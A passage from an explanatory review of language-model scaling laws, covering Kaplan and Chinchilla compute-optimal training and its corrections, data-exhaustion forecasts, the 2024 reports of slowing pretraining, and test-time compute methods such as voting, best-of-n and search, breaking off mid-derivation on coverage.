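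They also noticed that this rule couldn't hold indefinitely, because the dataset grows so slowly under it that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for a dataset of that size. They estimated that the two laws cross at around a trillion parameters and $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. But within two years DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a model with about two thirds of that much compute.

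### Splitting the budget equally

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the largest models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked whether DeepMind could have used Gopher's compute to train a better model. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size and training data.

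- They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best model size grew as $C^{0.50}$.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small can't make full use of the data, and one that is too large sees too little of it, so loss plotted against size forms a valley. The bottom of the valley moved as $C^{0.49}$.
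- They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs, which gave $C^{0.46}$.

All three exponents are close to a half, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model and its training data should each be about three times as large. For a budget like Gopher's, this gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula from the third method is

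$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the minimum loss, and the other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and a finite amount of training data.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times the data, for about the same compute. The formula gives these losses:

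| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Minimum loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's penalty for finite data was about five times its penalty for finite size, so moving compute from size to data reduced the total.

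Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Some of the gain may have come from a better training algorithm and more precise arithmetic in part of the process. Chinchilla's developers had only these two comparable runs at large scale, but a smaller test had the same result. With $10^{21}$ FLOPs, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, beat one of 4.7 billion, close to what Kaplan's rule implies.

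Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a small model well past that ratio. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Why a good fit led to the wrong model size

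Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 imply model sizes that differ more as compute grows. At Chinchilla's compute budget, Kaplan's formula implies a model of 500 to 800 billion parameters, roughly seven to twelve times the size of Chinchilla. Where it falls in that range depends on the correction for the number of tokens processed in each training step.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which sets how much the training algorithm adjusts the model at each step. Developers usually raise the rate during a warmup period and then lower it until training ends. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model, so when they judged a run partway through, it hadn't yet benefited from the lower rate. Shorter runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

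Later experiments showed that this explanation was mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the method one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives the results on one of their two datasets.

| Method | Exponent for best model size | Best tokens per parameter, over the range tested |
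|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's settings | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with a constant rate after warmup | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

(The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's team measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for the number of tokens per step.)

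Most of the errors affected small models more than large ones. The final layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for each possible token, takes up a larger share of compute in small models. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which for some small models was longer than the optimal length of the entire training run. Hoffmann's explanation was that the learning-rate schedule didn't match the length of each run, but correcting this changed the exponent by only 0.03.

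Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the gap between the two results to how the teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the part of the model that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate losses for models of the sizes Kaplan had used, then removed the embeddings from the count. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's. Porian and colleagues attribute less of the gap to counting, which may be because the smallest model in their experiments had 5 million parameters, while the simulation included models with under a thousand. Both studies found that the learning-rate schedule had little effect.

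None of this was visible in the quality of the fit. $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, is 1 when a curve passes through every point. It was 0.999 in the reproduction of Kaplan's method and 0.997 in the corrected version. A straight line fitted to results from small models can be almost perfect and still have the wrong slope if the experimenters unknowingly treated the smallest models differently.

### How much loss is left to remove

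The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, because they couldn't get the original data. The Chinchilla paper's formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the original paper's other two methods implied about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

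Rounding caused part of the problem. Hoffmann's team had estimated $\beta$ as 0.2849 but printed 0.28, which inflates the penalty for finite data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, their fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants, as they later confirmed. This also explains why they reported such a narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

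| | Constants as published | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss above the minimum | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The correction strengthened the main result, because all three methods now gave roughly equal growth in model size and data. The last two rows matter for forecasting, because both sets of constants give Chinchilla nearly the same loss, but the refitted set leaves over a third less room for improvement. That room depends on the minimum loss, which is extrapolated to infinite model size and data, so a small error in the fit can change it a lot.

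Under a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05, a millionfold increase in compute halves the loss. The refitted formula includes a minimum loss, and only the loss above it follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or 0.178. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the minimum. For a model like Chinchilla, that lowers total loss from 1.97 to 1.92, or less than 3%, and no amount of compute could halve it. For the same tenfold increase, the pure power law predicts a loss of 1.76, which is below the estimated minimum.

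The smaller exponent is still common in the literature. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a curve without a minimum loss find an exponent of about 0.05. Pearce and Song show that the two exponents can be reconciled, because over the range of small models a steeper curve that levels off towards a minimum looks much like a shallower one that doesn't. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) now applies the earlier formula for progress over time only to the loss above the minimum.

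Newer formulas have not solved the problem of extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a replacement on a large grid of training runs. The Chinchilla formula had an $R^2$ of 0.995, but its errors on the most distant extrapolations were about three times as large as those within the fitted range. The replacement halved the errors within that range but was barely more accurate on the most distant extrapolations. It had a clear advantage there only when both formulas were fitted to fewer runs.

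### A prediction made in advance

The best-known success of a pretraining law is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. Testing many settings is impractical for the largest runs, so OpenAI built its training system to behave consistently across scales. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They fitted a power law that levels off at a minimum loss, then extrapolated it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that wasn't in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using its partial results, and it was very accurate.

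This is stronger evidence than a good fit to past data, because the prediction could have failed. It was also a much longer extrapolation than Chinchilla's, whose budget was about 200 times the largest one in the fixed-budget experiments. But outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because OpenAI published a chart with compute as a fraction of GPT-4's and withheld the model's size, its data and the actual amount of compute. The company also chose which predictions to publish. The method depends on training the small and large models in the same way, so a developer who changes how it trains its models has to fit the curve again.

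Marcus's complaint that newer scaling laws lack this kind of precision is therefore fair if they are compared with the forecast of GPT-4's loss. But the pretraining laws never predicted a model's abilities as reliably as its loss, so the complaint is less fair if the comparison is with forecasts of abilities.

### From loss to skill

Most of the tokens that count towards a model's loss have little to do with any particular skill, so a model can get better at predicting text without improving at, say, algebra. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all parts of the Pile but scored worse in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics, where it got 32% and Gopher got 37%.

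The way a test is scored also affects the curve. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will solve the whole problem 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it solves 35%, and at 95%, 60%. Steady improvement in the steps looks like a sudden jump in the score. Scoring also matters for simpler tasks, such as image classification. Hestness and colleagues found that the error had an exponent of 0.31 when only the model's first guess counted, and 0.49 when any of its top five guesses could be right.

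Besides loss, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Its researchers averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. Taking logarithms turns the product of many step-by-step probabilities into a sum, which changes more smoothly than the product.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. According to the report, the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method works only if the small models solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't forecast performance on tasks that no existing model can do, which are the ones people most want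 to know about.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that loss predicted how well models performed on tasks, but that on some tasks performance began to improve only once loss had fallen below a certain threshold. If the small models' losses are all above it, their scores are close to guessing and can't be used to locate the threshold. A developer could then predict the next model's loss accurately without knowing whether it will be able to do the task.

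Performance on a task can even worsen as models grow and then improve. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise from the odds at the time and ignore how it turned out. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew. GPT-4 did far better than any of them, although extrapolating from their results would have predicted that it would do worse.

Researchers have since tried to fit scaling laws directly to scores on tests in which a model writes out its answer, as in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). This removes the need to convert loss into test scores. But the fit still requires smaller models to score clearly above zero, so it can't predict performance on tasks that only a larger model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss could hide what seem to be qualitative changes in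 capability, and the success of the GPT-4 forecast doesn't contradict that warning.

### Sparse models and shorter numbers

The formulas so far assume a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, in which part of the network consists of many blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, the approximation $C \approx 6ND$ holds only if $N$ counts just the parameters that each token uses. The total number of parameters becomes a separate variable, which a developer can increase without a matching increase in compute.

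Researchers have fitted separate scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Clark and others found that adding experts helped less as the model grew. They note that Clark's team, like Kaplan's, trained every model on the same number of tokens, and so may have underestimated the benefit of extra experts.

Shorter number formats raise a similar problem, since a lower-precision FLOP may also contribute less to training. Lu proposes keeping the law unchanged and measuring compute in a standard unit, the work that a dense model would do if all its numbers had the same precision. If a sparse or low-precision model reaches the same loss with less energy, that counts as an improvement in efficiency and does not change the law's exponent.

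This convention conveniently separates hardware and software savings from the returns to scale, and it fits the finding at Baidu that better designs lowered the curve without changing its slope. But Lu offers no new measurements showing that the slope stays the same for sparse or low-precision models. The convention could also hide a failure of the law. If the savings from sparsity shrink as models grow, as Clark's results suggest, the developer's actual returns get worse while the law in standard units looks unchanged. Checking this requires training dense and sparse models side by side at several scales, which few developers can afford at the largest scales.

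## Data as the scaled input, and the limits reached in 2024

The formulas for loss assume that a developer can always find more text. That was a safe assumption for a long time, and some researchers argued that collecting data was a better use of effort than inventing algorithms.

### More data against better algorithms

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied the narrow problem of choosing between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". It suited an experiment on scale because nobody had to label the text by hand. In well-edited text the writer has already picked the right word, so an experimenter can hide it and check whether a program restores it. Banko and Brill, who worked at Microsoft, assembled a billion words of news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, about a thousand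 times more than anyone had used for this problem. They trained four learning algorithms on larger and larger portions of it and tested them on a million words from the Wall Street Journal.

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of words, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. The lines were still rising at a billion words, while most researchers in the field were comparing algorithms on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill suggested that they reconsider how much time and money to put into algorithms and how much into text. (A line like this has to bend eventually, since accuracy can't pass 100%.)

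In 2009 the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made the general case for data in an opinion essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, writing that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" trained on less. The essay had no experiment of its own, but it had good examples. Speech recognition and translation had succeeded before easier tasks such as sorting documents, because people already produce transcripts and translations in bulk. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs worked badly with thousands of pictures and well with millions. The essay's advice on modelling has aged less well, because it favoured memorising short word sequences over learning the abstract representations that today's language models rely on.

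In the five years to 2017, chips became more powerful and computer vision networks grew larger, but the standard training set, ImageNet, stayed at about a million images. To test the effect of more data, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used a Google collection of 300 million images that an algorithm had labelled, with about 20% of the labels wrong. They trained a 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then trained each version further on tasks such as finding objects in a scene.

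Performance again grew with the logarithm of the data. On a standard object-detection test, replacing ImageNet with the full collection, which had about 250 times as many images, raised the score from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. A 152-layer network gained about 3 points from the extra images, while a 50-layer network gained less than 2, an early sign that data and model size have to grow together.

Adding data was a good way to improve results in these studies partly because data was cheap. It was also cheap for developers of language models as long as the web held far more text than they could afford to process.

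### Why compute-optimal training runs short of text

As compute grows, Chinchilla's rule calls for far more text than Kaplan's did. With 20 tokens per parameter, $N = D/20$, and putting this into $C = 6ND$ gives

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that training GPT-4 took about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, which by this formula requires 13 trillion tokens. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOPs requires 58 trillion. Developers who train on more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio need more data for the same compute.

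*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites statistics from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, to argue that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated the stock of web text in the 2024 revision of their paper. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, each with some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and counted four bytes to a token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion. Only 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but a developer can train on the same text several times, which they counted as up to a fivefold increase. Adjusting for both gave an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

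The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues averaged an extrapolation of that trend with a projection based on future compute budgets. They forecast that training sets will match the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, in a training run of about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOPs. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla, the forecast date is a year earlier.

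With demand growing that fast, even large errors in the estimated stock move the date only a little. A stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer if demand grew 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using private messages and closed social networks would add about a year and a half, but would seriously compromise users' privacy.

Their forecast has changed before, though. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original edition predicted high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revised edition counts filtered web pages and repeated training on the same text, and its median estimate is 2028. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much developers can get from imperfect text and from text they have already trained on.

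### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how useful it is to repeat training text. At each compute budget, they varied how much of the text was unique. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

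They summarised the results in a formula for $D'$, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15. The table gives the resulting amounts of text as multiples of $U$.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
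|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% of a fresh one |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |
| No limit | 16 | Approaches zero |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training once on four times as much text. Under Chinchilla's rule, compute grows with the square of the data, so four passes can support nearly 16 times the compute.

In practice, heavy repetition can make a model worse. In models trained for 44 passes, loss started to rise partway through, which the formula cannot represent. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. They compared each run directly with runs on fresh text, mostly using models of 23 to 361 million parameters.

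A second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as fresh text, in line with the earlier result. But for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after only four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Muennighoff's formula predicts that drop only after about 25 passes.

When Chai and Xiong held the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. On that trend, the largest models, which are hundreds of times bigger, would benefit from even fewer passes. When the text grew in proportion to the model, however, the best number barely changed, so it depends on the amount of unique text per parameter. Four passes look reasonably safe, but neither study included a model close to the size of the leading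 commercial ones.

### Filtering and synthetic data

Filtering makes a better training set out of the same crawl, though usually a smaller one. Villalobos and colleagues describe a filtered and deduplicated set of 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl that produced better models than hand-picked collections. In another experiment, discarding about 90% of the raw crawl gave the best result. They still expect little from better selection, because the gain in that experiment was smaller than the gain from tripling the amount of data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering mainly helped with noisy datasets. Adding computer code was more useful in their experiments and could make a limited supply of text go about twice as far, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

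The 2026 results suggest that developers should also be selective about which text they repeat. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, more predictable text lost value faster when repeated, and loss was much higher when a model trained on one block of text several times in a row than when the repeats were spread out.

Synthetic data, text that models write, has no obvious limit on quantity. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The difficulty is quality, as Banko and Brill found in 2001. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, used them to label more text, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the training text grew to 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% at 500 million. When they kept every machine-made label, accuracy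 fell to 76%. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%.

Villalobos and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on language models up to 2024. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output become less varied and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces the damage. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. It is much less clear that this success extends to ordinary prose, which no program can mark as right or wrong. In autumn 2025, Transformer, a publication about AI, still listed the need for better synthetic data among the bottlenecks companies were trying to remove.

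### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within about a week that bigger models were falling short of expectations. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes all three at length. OpenAI employees told The Information about Orion, a model in training that chief executive Sam Altman had expected to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3, and it might not have been any better at coding. Bloomberg confirmed this and added that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

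Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and had been one of the best-known believers in scale, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, adding that everyone was looking for the next thing. About a month later, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor noted in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that he was also talking about pretraining running out of data.

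Altman replied on X that "there is no wall", and Anthropic told Time that "we haven't seen any signs of deviations from scaling laws". All of them had money at stake. Sutskever's new company had much less compute than its rivals, and Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars.

Both sides could have been right. The employees' complaints concerned quality and coding, while the pretraining laws predict loss. Since even ten times the compute lowers a large model's loss only slightly, a model could match its predicted loss exactly and still disappoint the people who paid for it. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also hard to repeat. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told Time that GPT-4 had about 100 times GPT-3's compute. Repeating that increase would have taken up to a million GPUs, when the largest known cluster had 100,000.

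### Competing explanations

Gary Marcus thought that deep learning itself might be reaching its limits, or that there was not enough fresh data. A developer relying on Common Crawl could have been short of good new text by 2024. If 10 to 40% of Common Crawl is usable, it contains 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, while a training run with ten times GPT-4's compute needs about 41 trillion. This possible shortage fits the view of Narayanan and colleagues that models of GPT-4's class had already used most of the readily available sources. Estimates of the text stock put exhaustion later, around 2028, because they assume that developers can use the whole indexed web and train on it more than once. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI thought that the shortage was worst in mathematics and reasoning.

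A shortage of this kind makes progress more expensive but doesn't end it, because developers can repeat text, license it or look for new sources. It plausibly contributed to the reported problems, but outsiders can't check because developers keep their datasets secret.

Narayanan and colleagues also suggested possible engineering problems. A very large run can fail to converge, so that its loss stops falling properly, and a run spread over several data centres has to tolerate constant hardware faults. Alternatively, the models may have trained normally but been only slightly better than GPT-4, so their developers held them back or spent months fine-tuning them. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart, because in each case a large model goes unreleased.

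GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had called Orion, came out in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. OpenAI did finish and release the model, which is evidence that the large run had not simply failed. But Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, which shows how much a rival could achieve by means other than size. Similarly, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet it wasn't clearly better than smaller competitors. Some observers blamed weaker algorithms, which would make Grok 4 a poor test of scale alone.

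### Why GPT-5 used less compute

Each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer describes Epoch's two-part explanation.

One is a shortage of chips. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOPs, about 20 times the estimate for GPT-4 above, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably closer to half the fleet, for three months. OpenAI also needed compute to serve its users, which by one estimate took 44% of the total, and to run experiments to find which training methods work. Building a model 100 times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. He thought one every three years might be feasible,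 though that still requires nearly fivefold growth a year.

The other part is that teaching a pretrained model to reason through problems before answering gave comparable gains, for a time, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a much larger pretraining run. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer, which it could do with a reasoning model but not with a pretraining run ten times larger.

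This account explains more than a data shortage does. If a lack of text had been the only problem, OpenAI would have had no reason to train with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, since it could have trained on the same text again with better methods. But the account relies largely on outside estimates because OpenAI hasn't published the figures.

People who had worked on the models mostly agreed that the pause was temporary. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would pick up again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Rohan Pandey, another former OpenAI researcher, said that critics were judging too early, before the new data centres had been built. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that a laboratory wants to be sure of its algorithm before it commits to a long and costly run, which is a reason to wait even if scaling has not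 hit a wall.

Epoch's researchers thought that the economics would soon favor pretraining again. Spending on reasoning training was growing so fast that it was approaching the cost of pretraining, and they doubted that this growth could last much more than a year. They expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6's test scores can't confirm that forecast, because they don't measure compute. Josh You of Epoch did not expect a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOPs until 2027.

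The evidence up to autumn 2025 fits a slowdown in pretraining much better than an end to it. Pretraining slowed mainly because labs used scarce GPUs for other work. A shortage of text probably also made the next large run less attractive, but no public evidence shows loss departing from its predicted curve, so the pretraining law appears to have still held when reasoning training became the main source of gains. Reasoning training couldn't replace pretraining outright, because it starts from a pretrained model.

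## Buying accuracy with repeated attempts and search

Developers can also improve a trained model's answers without changing its parameters. They run it many times on the same question, or have it explore several approaches, and pick the best result. Game-playing programs did this long before language models, and some of the clearest measurements of how much extra test-time compute helps come from games.

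### Thinking time in poker and Hex

For years, poker researchers used most of their computation before play began. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, so they solved a simplified version of the game, and the program looked up its moves during play. Noam Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, recalls that the yearly contest between poker programs had become a competition to scale up models. In 2015 he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University matched their program Claudico against four top professionals, and it lost by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per 100 hands.

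A chess program can plan ahead from the position on the board. In poker this isn't safe, because the best move also depends on what the opponent could have won by playing differently earlier. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin game. Player 1 sees how the coin lands, then either sells it or plays on. Selling earns 50 cents after heads and loses 50 cents after tails. If Player 1 plays on, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins one if it is wrong. Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time. If the two sale prices swap, Player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing game hasn't changed.

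Brown and Sandholm solved this by computing a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then working out a finer one during play for the part the players had reached. They constrained the finer strategy so that it was no easier to exploit than the rough one. Their next program, Libratus, used this method and beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands, as Brown recounts in *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*.

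Brown, who later joined OpenAI, said in a TED talk that 20 seconds of thinking per hand improved the poker program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. According to the show notes for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with him, a given amount of test-time compute is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times that amount in model size. The gap between these figures suggests that poker doesn't provide a single ratio that can be applied to other tasks.

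Jones (2021) measured the tradeoff between training and test-time compute more carefully in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions with a tree search that looks ahead. A larger search examines more positions and takes more test-time compute. On a 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a 15-fold cut in test-time compute at the same playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

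That rate depends on how strong the player is. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the experiment and found that strength followed an S-curve as either kind of compute increased. For weak players, ten times the training compute could replace about 40 times the search compute. For strong players, it took about 40 times the training compute to replace 13 times the search compute, and near perfect play, one could no longer replace the other.

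In February 2023, Brown said on the AI company Imbue's podcast (2023) that language-model researchers were scaling up training while the compute for each answer stayed fixed. Search had worked well in games partly because the rules determine who has won. There are usually no such rules for judging a language model's answer, so developers needed other ways to choose among attempts.

### How the methods choose an answer

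The software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities, so running the model again on the same question can produce a different answer. The methods below all use this variation.

| Method | What the model produces | What selects | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Many complete answers | A count of matching final answers | The most common answer |
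| Best-of-n | $n$ complete answers | A verifier's score for each | The highest-scoring answer |
| Beam search | A few partial answers, extended step by step | A score for each partial answer | The best completed answer |
| Tree search | Branching partial answers | An estimate of how promising each branch is | The best path found |

A verifier is anything that checks whether a candidate answer is right, such as a set of program tests, a proof checker or another model.

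Majority voting needs no verifier, but it only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. With enough votes, the winner is almost always the answer the model is most likely to give. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives an example in which the model produces the right answer only 35% of the time, but that answer can still win because its strongest rival appears 10% of the time. If the most likely answer is wrong, more votes make the mistake more certain. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is right. Voting raised the score of Google's mathematics model Minerva on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the score stopped rising before 100 samples, according to Brown.

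Best-of-n has a different kind of diminishing return. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) scored thousands of answers with a reward model, a neural network trained to rate answers. The highest scores closely followed the upper tail of a normal distribution. If the whole distribution were normal, the best of 10 answers would on average score 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would score 2.5 and the best of 1,000 would score 3.2. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. These scores are only the reward model's ratings, so higher scores don't guarantee that more answers are right.

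Beam and tree search are meant to save compute by judging unfinished answers. Beam search keeps a fixed number of them at each step and drops the rest, while tree search can return to a branch it had left. Either search may misjudge a partial answer and discard it, even though it would have succeeded. Li and colleagues' method sits between best-of-n and a full tree search. It generates several partial answers, completes each a few times and scores the results. From those scores it predicts how good the best of many completions would be for each partial answer, then uses the remaining compute on the most promising one. In their experiments, this got higher rewards than best-of-n with the same compute.

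### Coverage, and where its power law comes from

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The average of this quantity over a set of problems is called coverage, or pass@k. The table shows how the quantity grows for three problems of different difficulty.

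| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average of the three | 4% | 25% | 58% | 88% |

The chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across problems falls much more slowly, because after many attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest problem.

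A real benchmark has a whole range of difficulties. Suppose the success rates $p$ are spread between 0 and 1 with density $0.3\,p^{-0.7}$. Hard problems are then common, with a quarter of them below a 1% success rate and an eighth below 0.1%. The share still unsolved after $k$ attempts is
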